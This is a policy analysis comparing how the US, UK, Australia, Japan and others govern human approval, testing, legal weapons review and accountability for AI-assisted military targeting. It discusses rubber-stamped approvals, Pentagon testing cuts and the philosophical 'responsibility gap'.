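Supporters of requiring approval for each attack base their argument on the law of war. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is near the target when the weapon arrives and on how much destroying the target would help at that moment. Both can change within minutes, so an earlier decision may be out of date. If only people can weigh these things, a person has to do so shortly before the weapon strikes.

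In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose giving software more freedom to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, but requiring "immediate human evaluation and approval" for designating and attacking targets. They accept that this takes time but argue that the delay can make judgements more accurate. In their view, the assessment of proportionality "exists solely within human reasoning". They also want field supervisors to be able to halt a system at once, and they want a permanent record of what the software and the people did.

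This answers the argument from speed for planned strikes, where a delay of a few minutes usually matters little. It works badly for the ship, because a proportionality assessment is useless if it ends after the missile has hit. The essay does not discuss missile defence. An advocate of approval could make an exception for it, since few civilians are at risk, and still keep most of the argument for requiring approval of land attacks.

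Approval also limits the damage from a software fault. If an army sends out 80 munitions whose software mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, all of them may attack water tankers before anyone notices. An operator who must approve each target might reject the third or fourth and stop the rest. Limits on where and when the munitions can attack reduce this danger but do not remove it, since the tankers may well be inside the permitted area.

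Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in Geneva in September 2025, according to The Cove. Australia was not among them. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard than those in most national plans, but it is not the same as requiring a person to approve each attack. Some who use the phrase would accept automatic missile defence.

### When approval becomes a formality

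Critics reply that a person can approve a target without judging it. The Cove illustrates this with a fictional Australian commander who receives a recommendation at 2.47 am. A partner country supplied the AI model, and its intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser. The commander authorises the strike, and nothing goes wrong.

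The commander's contribution is hard to identify. A commander cannot repeat 16 hours of analysis in 90 seconds, and the score does not show whether the model was trained on this kind of terrain or whether the intelligence it used was wrong. The commander can ask a question or two, look for an obvious mistake and refuse. These powers matter, but an officer who has seen 50 sound recommendations in a row will probably use them less on the next one. If headquarters also counts a refusal as a delay, the approval protects the institution more than it protects people near the target.

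The Cove proposes ways to make the approval more substantive. Staff would state aloud the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each point. A second officer would have to agree if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold. A legal adviser would ask five questions. The most valuable is whether evidence that does not depend on the AI shows that the target is lawful. If nobody has such evidence, an honest answer would stop the strike or send it back for more work.

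These steps take time, so an army that adopts them will approve fewer targets or need more staff. A government that promises human approval but accepts neither consequence is promising only that someone will sign off on each attack. The risk of rubber-stamping is a good reason to specify what approval involves but a weak reason to abolish it, because even an officer with 90 seconds may still notice that the "launcher" is a crane and stop the attack.

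A well-written rule would require a person to approve each target on land when time allows, and set minimum standards for what that person must see. No government in the comparison has published such a rule.

### Nuclear weapons

Several governments promise human control of every decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised in its Defence AI Strategy of the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The two countries and France jointly committed to human control in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control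 over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that later governments can replace, but they are much firmer than anything the same governments have said about conventional weapons.

A missile fired between Russia and the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have only a few minutes to decide after officials confirm the warning. Governments have accepted this time pressure because a wrong decision would be irreversible and could kill millions of people. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A system that launched automatically on that warning could have started a nuclear war.

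The rule is also easy for these governments to follow. A president may never have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so there is no daily list of targets to approve. Submarines that are hard to find can retaliate hours or days later, so a country need not fire within minutes to deter an attack. Leaders already keep the authority to use nuclear weapons in very few hands, and they do not want to share it with machines or lower-ranking officers. Each side also benefits if its rival follows the rule, since a false alarm in the rival's computers could start a war that destroys both.

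Few of these reasons apply to a ship's gun, which has to fire within seconds, or to a war in which officers approve hundreds of strikes a week. Planned strikes on buildings are more like the nuclear case, because there is usually time to decide and nobody can undo a mistake. The main difference is that they involve many more decisions, so having people make each one properly takes more work.

A president can keep full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons while relying on an AI system's report that missiles are approaching. The nuclear promises leave this gap, which also exists for targeting software. The 2022 American wording partly addresses it by covering actions critical to "informing" the decision, but it does not specify what the person must check. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself.

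## How systems must be tested and legally reviewed

An officer who approves strikes proposed by software needs to know how often the software is wrong, and in what conditions. Suppose a program scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are rocket launchers. It recognises 95% of the launchers but also wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, so the officer's list contains 19 launchers and 49 other vehicles. An officer who has heard only that the program is "95% accurate" will trust that list far too much. From the test results, the officer would know to expect most entries to be wrong, and might learn which kinds of lorry the program mistakes for launchers.

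Testing matters just as much when people set a system's limits in advance or can only switch it off. A commander who confines a munition to one valley relies on its navigation to keep it there when the enemy jams satellite signals. An operator watching a ship's gun can stop a mistaken attack only after recognising the mistake, which is hard for someone who has never seen the gun fail.

### Why AI is hard to test

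Testers can try only a small share of the situations in which a weapon will be used. If a munition picks the right target in all 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials.

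The limits of testing are more serious for machine learning than for older software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", a rapid fall in performance when a model's inputs differ from its training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Trials can make this worse. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well on a European range, it may do badly in the tropics, even if its original training data included tropical terrain. Such failures are also hard to predict by inspecting the model, because engineers often cannot tell why it made a particular choice.

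Updating a system after it has been fielded can invalidate earlier test results. A retrained model might recognise a new decoy but confuse trucks and buses that the old model could tell apart. A model that isn't updated can also perform worse over time, without anyone noticing, as the enemy's vehicles and camouflage change.

An enemy will also look for failures and cause them deliberately. A model may misidentify one launcher in a hundred because of a certain pattern of netting. Once the enemy discovers this, it can put the same netting on every launcher, and a 1% error rate on the test range could approach 100% in war.

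### Testing duties in the United States, Britain and Japan

Under Directive 3000.09, the US military service that develops an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must test it. During development, engineers check the hardware and software against their specifications and look for faults. Operational tests then show how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's research chief oversees the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office (DOT&E), sets standards for operational tests. The director also approves test plans for the largest programmes and for others on the office's oversight list.

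The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a trial against vehicles parked in the open would not be enough. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. The directive does not quantify its standard of "sufficient confidence" and leaves minimum reliability thresholds to the research chief's programme of work.

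After a weapon's first operational tests, the military service must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The US Department of Defense treats a weapon as having a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. If an update adds or revises a state, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can order tests of the weapon's behaviour in that state. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it attack without tracking first, DOT&E can require new operational tests of the whole system.

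These duties apply on every procurement route, whether or not a weapon is on DOT&E's list, and the urgent-need waiver does not remove them. But the waiver can remove the senior review in which officials check the test results before fielding. If the weapon is not on DOT&E's list, the service that wants it could then be the main judge of its own tests.

Britain's JSP 936 relies more on assurance, a documented case that a system is safe and works as intended. Project teams build this case throughout the system's life. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, they must ensure that the system performs reliably within its "operational design domain", the conditions it was designed for. They must also monitor it in service and include AI-specific hazards in the wider safety case. Suppliers have to provide evidence too, including evidence of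 where their data came from.

This standard suits AI because it ties every claim about reliability to stated conditions. A team can say that its software works in deserts by day but that nobody has tested it in towns. But a commander under pressure may use the system outside those conditions, where the test evidence offers little help.

The UK Ministry of Defence lets teams fall short of a requirement if they manage the added risk, so whoever owns that risk must decide whether missing evidence matters. On urgent purchases, the training guide *The UK's AI Principles* cautions that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage," but accepts that teams may need a different approach to handling and owning risk.

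The ministry first gave teams early versions of assurance questions and a template for a "model card", which typically records a model's purpose, training data and known limits. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, according to Burges Salmon. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) covers the practical challenges that remain in turning the directive into routine work.

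Japan reviews research projects before there is a finished weapon to test. Under the defence ministry's 2025 guideline, officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive effect. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which includes checking whether the system would operate without any human involvement, and then a technical review of matters such as human control and protection against malfunctions. Reviews at this stage can't measure how often a finished weapon makes mistakes.

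Russia and India have published less guidance that an engineer could apply. Their statements to the United Nations do not specify who must run the tests or what result would keep a weapon out of service.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds Britain, Japan and Australia as parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party but requires legal reviews under its own directives.

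Lawyers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target. They can answer the last question for a rifle from its design, but for the circling munition described earlier they need test results that show how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher, and in what surroundings. If the review ends before the trials, the lawyers can only assess how the designers expect the munition to perform.

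Australia has committed to reviewing new weapons, including those that use AI, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. This is the firmest part of its policy, because the treaty binds the government and contains no waiver for urgent need. But Article 36 does not specify a procedure or how much evidence a reviewer needs, and states do not have to publish their findings. Australia could meet the obligation with months of trials or with a short memorandum, and the public would probably not know which it had used.

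Software also makes it unclear when a legal review is required. The American directive requires one when a military service modifies a weapon, but does not define how much retraining counts as a modification. A program that only proposes targets may or may not count as a "means or method of warfare". If a government decides that it does not, the program can influence hundreds of attacks without a weapons review.

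| Country | Who tests or reviews | When | Standard | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The service developing the weapon; DOT&E oversees operational tests of listed programmes | Before fielding and after changes | "Sufficient confidence" in realistic conditions | The urgent-need waiver does not cover tests |
| Britain | The project team, with evidence from suppliers | Throughout the system's life | Reliable in the conditions it was designed for | A team may fall short if it manages the risk |
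| Japan | Defence ministry reviewers | During research and development | Legal, policy and technical requirements | Staff "should comply"; finished imports are outside the guideline |
| Australia | The government, through Article 36 reviews | During development or before adoption | Lawful under international law | The treaty contains no waiver |

### A targeting program on paper

Software that proposes targets falls outside Directive 3000.09, so its testing and oversight depend on general procurement rules. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well those rules work by taking a hypothetical program through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procurement route for software. The program, called Targeting AI, would combine camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets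 to a person.

At each step, the researchers searched the governing documents for specific requirements for the project team, such as writing a plan, appointing someone or passing a review. They graded the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five subjects: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. They also took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps to separate AI-specific problems from faults in the pathway as a whole.

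The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For Targeting AI, the guidance was explicit on testing but only partial on the other four subjects. The core documents say little about software whose behaviour varies, and the useful detail is in supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI office. A team that misses this guidance may test a targeting model as if its behaviour were fixed.

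Lugo and Davis found plenty of general guidance on human oversight, including accountability, limits on use and ways to switch a system off. But the pathway does not require the team to write an oversight plan, and it has no fixed review before development begins to check that a person can override the software. The programme manager must produce strategies for testing, cybersecurity and product support, while planning how an officer would recognise and reject a bad target is left to the manager's initiative.

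The Pentagon's guidance on maintenance also does not specify how far performance must fall before a model should be retrained, or when a changed model needs new authorisation. A team could therefore install a substantially different model as a routine software update.

One researcher did all the grading, because the other had much less experience of defence procurement, so nobody checked the grades independently. The program was also imaginary, and a capable manager might fill the gaps the study identified. The study's collection of documents dates from November 2025, when Hegseth announced an overhaul of procurement, and some of them may have changed since. The main finding on oversight is still fairly secure, since other researchers can check whether the pathway requires an oversight plan by reading it.

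Lugo and Davis recommend a special track for AI within the pathway. Planning documents would have to cover human oversight, and a review would check that content. The added burden would be small compared with that of discovering after fielding that officers cannot tell when a program has gone wrong.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. In the memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year while the office continued to perform its statutory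 duties.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The authorised civilian posts in its table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. News reports on the audit give a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

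Not all of that fall reflects weaker oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or closed, while DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention. The coverage of fast-track projects is more worrying. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one rapid procurement route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests. They also told the auditors that they had taken on weapons outside their expertise and lacked specialists in electronic warfare, which includes jamming drones.

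Hegseth defended the wider push for speed in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. His argument is sound when troops have no defence against a new threat, because an imperfect weapon may protect them better than none. But an undiscovered fault becomes an operational risk as soon as a unit takes the weapon into combat. Spending less on testing can also cost more overall if the services later have to repair hundreds of weapons.

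Opponents made similar points from the start. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth in a letter to reverse a decision that she said would lead to service members' deaths and waste public money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, stresses in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational tests show whether a weapon is useful in combat, not merely whether it meets its specifications. GAO's auditors concluded that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but they did not report a confirmed case.

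The cuts matter particularly for autonomous weapons because, under the directive, DOT&E sets the standards for operational tests and decides which updates require retesting. A service must still test a weapon that DOT&E does not oversee, but no independent tester has to approve the test plan.

Outsiders can also see less of the test results now. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". That concern is reasonable for future reports but much less convincing for the old ones, which foreign governments have had years to download.

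Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the public reports help ensure that the services correct dangerous faults. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress. Officials with the right credentials can still read the reports, so commanders can still learn about a weapon's faults, but the withdrawal makes it harder for voters and independent researchers to notice when nobody has corrected those faults.

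### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons against drones ("counter-UAS" in military shorthand). Lawyers should now finish reviewing these weapons "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information", according to a department release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use the weapons, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law.

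The memo also addresses other delays. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of drone defence.

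Hegseth's reason is that small drones already endanger American bases, while approvals can take months. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones." Much of this is reasonable. If the Army's lawyers have already reviewed a jammer, the Air Force gains little from having its own lawyers repeat the review. A base also can't use the device until it has a radio licence for it.

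Critics have focused on the testing office and seem to have said little about the ten-day target. Whether ten days is enough depends on the weapon and on what counts as "necessary information". It is ample for a familiar jammer, but an interceptor that uses AI to choose among objects over a town is harder to review, because lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes a light aircraft or a delivery drone for an attacker. The target does little harm if lawyers can insist on having those results before the ten days begin. But if a commander can declare the file complete without them, the lawyers may have to approve a weapon based on the manufacturer's claims.

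The incentives favour approval. An official who refuses has to justify the decision to a task force whose job is to field drone defences quickly. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrected memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Recording the risk of a mistaken attack just as prominently would allow a fairer comparison of the two risks.

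A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a drone attack is usually exempt from the directive's senior review, so testing and legal review are usually the main checks before it enters service. If the manufacturer later retrains the gun's software to recognise a new kind of drone, the military service must repeat the safety review only if the change is material and creates new risk. It may need to test the new software to find out whether the change meets those conditions.

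## Who answers for an AI-assisted attack

Nearly every national plan says people remain accountable for what military AI does. Suppose a targeting program labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. An officer approves the target, a commander orders the strike, and four farm workers die. The British and Australian rules would help an investigator find out who was in charge of the program and who had accepted its risks, but would help much less in establishing what the officer saw before approving the target. Even if someone were found accountable, it's possible that nobody would be punished and the families would receive no payment.

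### Four meanings of "accountable"

| Meaning | Who answers | What an investigator must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual | An attack on civilians with intent or knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | The superior knew, or had enough information to conclude, that subordinates were breaking the law, and failed to act |
| Internal discipline | A member of the forces or an official | Neglect of duty or breach of an order |
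| State responsibility | The government | A violation of international law by its forces |

The farm strike would probably not lead to a conviction for a war crime. The officer believed the lorry was a launcher, and even a careless mistake differs from a decision to attack civilians. A national military court might still punish negligence, depending on the country's law.

Command responsibility is narrower in law than in everyday military speech. The Cove proposes basing accountability for AI-assisted strikes on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require commanders to prevent and punish breaches by people under their command. A program is not a subordinate in this sense. If an officer took all feasible precautions and was still wrong, there was no breach for the commander to prevent. The doctrine fits better if the commander knew that officers were approving target lists without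 reading them and let them continue.

A military can discipline an officer for breaching a binding directive even if the officer did not break the law of war. A strategy that only states aims contains little that a disciplinary board could cite.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the same protocol, it answers for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But a strike that a reasonable commander could have ordered on the available information may violate no rule. The government can then choose whether to pay the victims' families.

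JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being. The details are in an unpublished internal policy. The requirement appears in a passage about reporting ethical concerns, so it is unclear whether the family of a civilian harmed in an attack abroad could use these avenues.

### One mistaken strike, from developer to operator

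Several people contributed to the deaths in this example. The developer trained the program on very few pictures of farm vehicles. The tester tried it only in desert. A procurement official accepted the results, and the commander used the program in farming country. The operator, here the officer who approved the target, looked at the picture for 40 seconds. The table shows what an investigator could use from the published rules at each stage.

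| Person | Britain | Australia | United States (targeting software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Origin of the data, known errors of the model, a named person responsible for the data | Documented risks and limitations | A principle that data and methods be auditable |
| Tester | Results across the approved operating conditions | Testing, to no stated standard | A testing strategy |
| Procurement official | Evidence for decisions about ethical risk | Documented transfer of accountability | The programme manager's plans |
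| Commander | Who is accountable in each agreed context of use | Documented delegations | General military rules and the law of war |
| Operator | Training, and a notice that AI helped to make the product | Accountable for their own contribution | No oversight plan required |

Britain's directive helps the investigator most. If the developer listed farm vehicles as a known weakness and the commander ignored the warning, the commander is at fault. If there was no warning because nobody had tested the program on farmland, the investigator turns to the tester and the official who accepted the tests. When the ethical risk is major or higher, the UK Ministry of Defence also wants teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. That record would show whether anyone had considered leaving the job to analysts.

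The British directive does not expressly require the forces to keep a record of the picture the operator saw, the program's confidence score or how long the operator took. Without these records, it is hard to tell a careless officer from one misled by the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record an argument by Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that a false output from decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what the software produces. An investigator who followed this reasoning would ask what other evidence the officer could have opened, and whether 40 seconds was long enough to open it.

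Participants in the same meeting called traceability a key concept and suggested that future doctrine cover cases in which several AI systems each inform a small step. In the farm strike, one program might have mistranslated a phone call about pipes, another picked out the satellite image, and a third moved the lorry to the top of the list. A log from the third program alone would not include the mistranslation.

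The Cove published a contributor's proposal to keep a record of every AI-derived strike, which so far is only a suggestion. Each record would contain the model, its confidence score, the evidence staff used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would review these records together. This would help more than a file on a single strike, because a reviewer who saw three strikes on farm lorries in one month would recognise a pattern that no single unit could see.

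The British and Australian AI policies contain only a limited duty to investigate. Britain requires a review before a misbehaving system returns to use, and Australia lists post-incident reviews among its control measures. Neither policy sets a deadline or requires publication, and both mainly concern whether the system is fit for use. States must investigate suspected war crimes in any case, but an honest mistake may not count as one.

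Other countries' public texts usually identify only one part of the chain. Israel's procedure should lead an internal investigator to the people who approved the target, but the IDF's public summary contains little about who built and tested the software. Russia places responsibility on the official who orders the use of a weapon. Japan's reference to "ultimate command and responsibility" would not help an investigator decide who was responsible for the farm strike.

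### Britain's responsible AI officers

JSP 936 requires each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). According to the ministry's October 2025 progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, 17 organisations have one, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. When a program moves from development into operations, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the new owner has proper lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

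The UK Ministry of Defence calls the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", so the RAISO would not answer for a bad strike. RAISOs do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for using them in operations. Most risks stay with local project owners. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describe organisations nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", so the post seems to have started under that title. The later title, which drops "accountable", describes the job better. Other people would have to explain the farm strike itself, but the Army's RAISO would have to explain why the Army had no working process for catching untested uses.

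The progress report describes the work as "formative", and every RAISO's statement identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but a substantial minority had not. Some organisations had begun to appoint working-level officers to report AI incidents. This could be the most useful change for an investigator, because these officers are close enough to a unit to hear about a mistake while people still remember it.

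Outsiders cannot use the report to judge whether the system works. The UK Ministry of Defence does not say how many incidents occurred, how many systems were halted or how many approvals were refused. It promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. The evidence also comes from organisations' self-assessments, which may be why the ministry can conclude that governance everywhere matches the level of AI activity. In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that they were considering updating the whole policy and might work on clearer governance.

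### American posts after the 2026 strategy

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which was prominent in the Pentagon's 2022 pathway, used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that the deputy secretary moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025 to drive the adoption of AI. The office has also lost many senior leaders and technical staff, and its post of chief technology officer "no longer exists", according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. These losses leave fewer experienced people for responsible-AI work, although they were not limited to the staff who do it.

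The January 2026 strategy keeps the phrase "responsible AI" but changes its emphasis. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", quoted in Defense One (2026), it forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. This rule concerns a model's outputs and would be of little use in establishing who approved an attack. The strategy is not reported to have abolished the responsible-AI posts, but it is unclear who holds them now.

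A new Barrier Removal Board may matter more than any change of title. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department's own rules require most of the records an investigator would want, such as those on training data and known errors. Read literally, the board's power would let it waive those rules to speed up a project. It is not known whether the board has done so.

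By contrast, the president's memorandum of June 2026 requires systems to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House. This requirement is more secure than the Pentagon's own, because a Pentagon board could hardly waive a presidential order. But it is so general that the Pentagon might satisfy it with an organisation chart.

### Australia's rule and reports to legislatures

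Australia has the plainest rule on individual accountability. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to be accountable for the "actions, outcomes and decisions" of every AI-enabled function. This officer can delegate tasks but stays accountable for them, and under the policy "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology." When a system passes to another officer, for example from purchasing to service, the transfer and the system's risks must be documented.

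This would spare an investigator weeks of being sent from one office to another. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, who are more likely to work in an office than in an operations room. Like all other officials, the commander who ordered the strike is accountable for a "contribution". The policy sets no penalty and gives no rule for dividing the blame between a manager who chose a weak form of human control and a commander who relied on it. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard a commander must meet when acting on an AI recommendation, so a disciplinary board would have to work one out after the event.

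Legislatures get general information about these systems and little about individual errors. British RAISOs' statements go to a civil servant, and the ministry says its evidence gives assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". JSP 936 does not require the ministry to send the statements themselves to members of Parliament. Australian parliamentary committees can question defence officials, and the Auditor-General can examine the department's performance, but a committee has to know about a strike before it can ask about the software. The US Congress receives notices of changes to Directive 3000.09, but would not learn from them that a program had mistaken pipes for rockets.

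### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that no amount of record-keeping will always find someone who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name, writing about learning machines in general. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it.
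2. A machine that learns while operating can change the rules by which it acts, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could justly answer for it:

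1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could not have predicted.
3. The commander is not fairly responsible for choices that the orders did not determine.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

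Both arguments are strongest for machines that act more independently than most of those in this comparison. The program in the farm strike did not rewrite its own rules, and a person approved the target. Matthias's second premise still partly applies, because engineers often cannot predict which unusual images a model will misclassify, even when its software does not change.

Armed forces usually dispute Sparrow's third premise. They argue that the commander chose to use the weapon knowing that it might fail, and so must answer for the result. Sparrow considered this reply and accepted that a commander who fires long-range artillery takes responsibility for shells that miss, but he thought the comparison became unfair as the machine's own choices explained more of what happened. The JSP 936 directive effectively adopts the armed forces' view, since it tells teams to divide tasks between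 people and software so that there is "no accountability gap".

### A commander who could not have known

The claim that the commander answers for the attack is easy to accept when the commander was careless. In a harder case, the program had passed good trials on farmland, the officer had checked a second source, and the mistake came from an arrangement of pipes and shadows that no tester had met. The commander committed no crime, tolerated no breach by subordinates and disobeyed no order. Here the commander answers for the attack only in the sense of having to explain the decision and help prevent another mistake, not in the sense of deserving punishment.

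Some military traditions hold commanders responsible for failures they did not personally cause. A ship's captain, for example, can lose command after the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep and a junior officer was steering. Applying this rule to AI would give commanders a strong reason to question a program before relying on it. It would also punish some commanders who had done everything right, and might encourage others to hide mistakes or refuse software that works well.

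Much of the apparent gap closes if the investigator looks at error rates as well as the single error. Suppose that 1% of the targets officers approve with the program are wrong, and that a headquarters expects to strike 500. Whoever accepted the program could foresee about five wrong targets, even though nobody could have foreseen that this lorry would be one of them. That person decided that five was acceptable, and the investigator can fairly ask why. Britain's approval system helps because it records who accepted which risk. The commander is also answerable for using a program whose error rate nobody has measured, because that means choosing to take an unknown risk with other people's lives.

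Even competent testing would miss some failures. These resemble a bomb that goes astray because of a hidden crack in a fin, which most people would call an accident. Sparrow's objection that the machine made a choice is persuasive for his imagined aircraft, but much less so for software that misclassified pipes as rockets.

A more common difficulty arises when each person made a small, excusable mistake. The tester followed an incomplete plan, the official trusted the tester, and the commander trusted the official. Perhaps none of them deserves serious punishment, although together they caused four deaths. State responsibility matters most in such cases. Yet the Australian policy includes no promise of an explanation to the families, and the British directive includes only the reference to redress.

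### When the ministry cannot inspect the model

These methods require records and tests that a commercial supplier may withhold from the ministry. An investigator is more concerned with what a supplier may keep secret than with which uses it may forbid, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Suppose the targeting program relied on a company's general-purpose model, and the company updated it two days before the farm strike. The army would have tested only the old version. The investigator would need both versions to find out whether the update caused the mistake, but the company might have deleted one and regard the other as a trade secret.

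Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call these problems "version drift" and "audit asymmetry". Users who see only the supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed or altered an answer. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model. This software would log the version, the request, any rules it triggered and what people did with the answer, and would let the forces switch to another supplier. The paper promotes its authors' own design and reports no experiment, so it is weak evidence that the design would work. The logs would still be useful for showing which version labelled the lorry, though not why it did so.

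The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to document the origin of all data used to train and test an AI system. This is feasible for a model trained on the ministry's own drone footage, but hard to imagine for one trained on much of the internet. The requirement is weaker for supplier contracts, which "should" address access to data, algorithms and models. Where intellectual property prevents full visibility, teams should find another way to understand the system well enough. If the ministry cannot tolerate the remaining uncertainty, it must not adopt the AI, though the staff who make that decision may be under orders to field it quickly.

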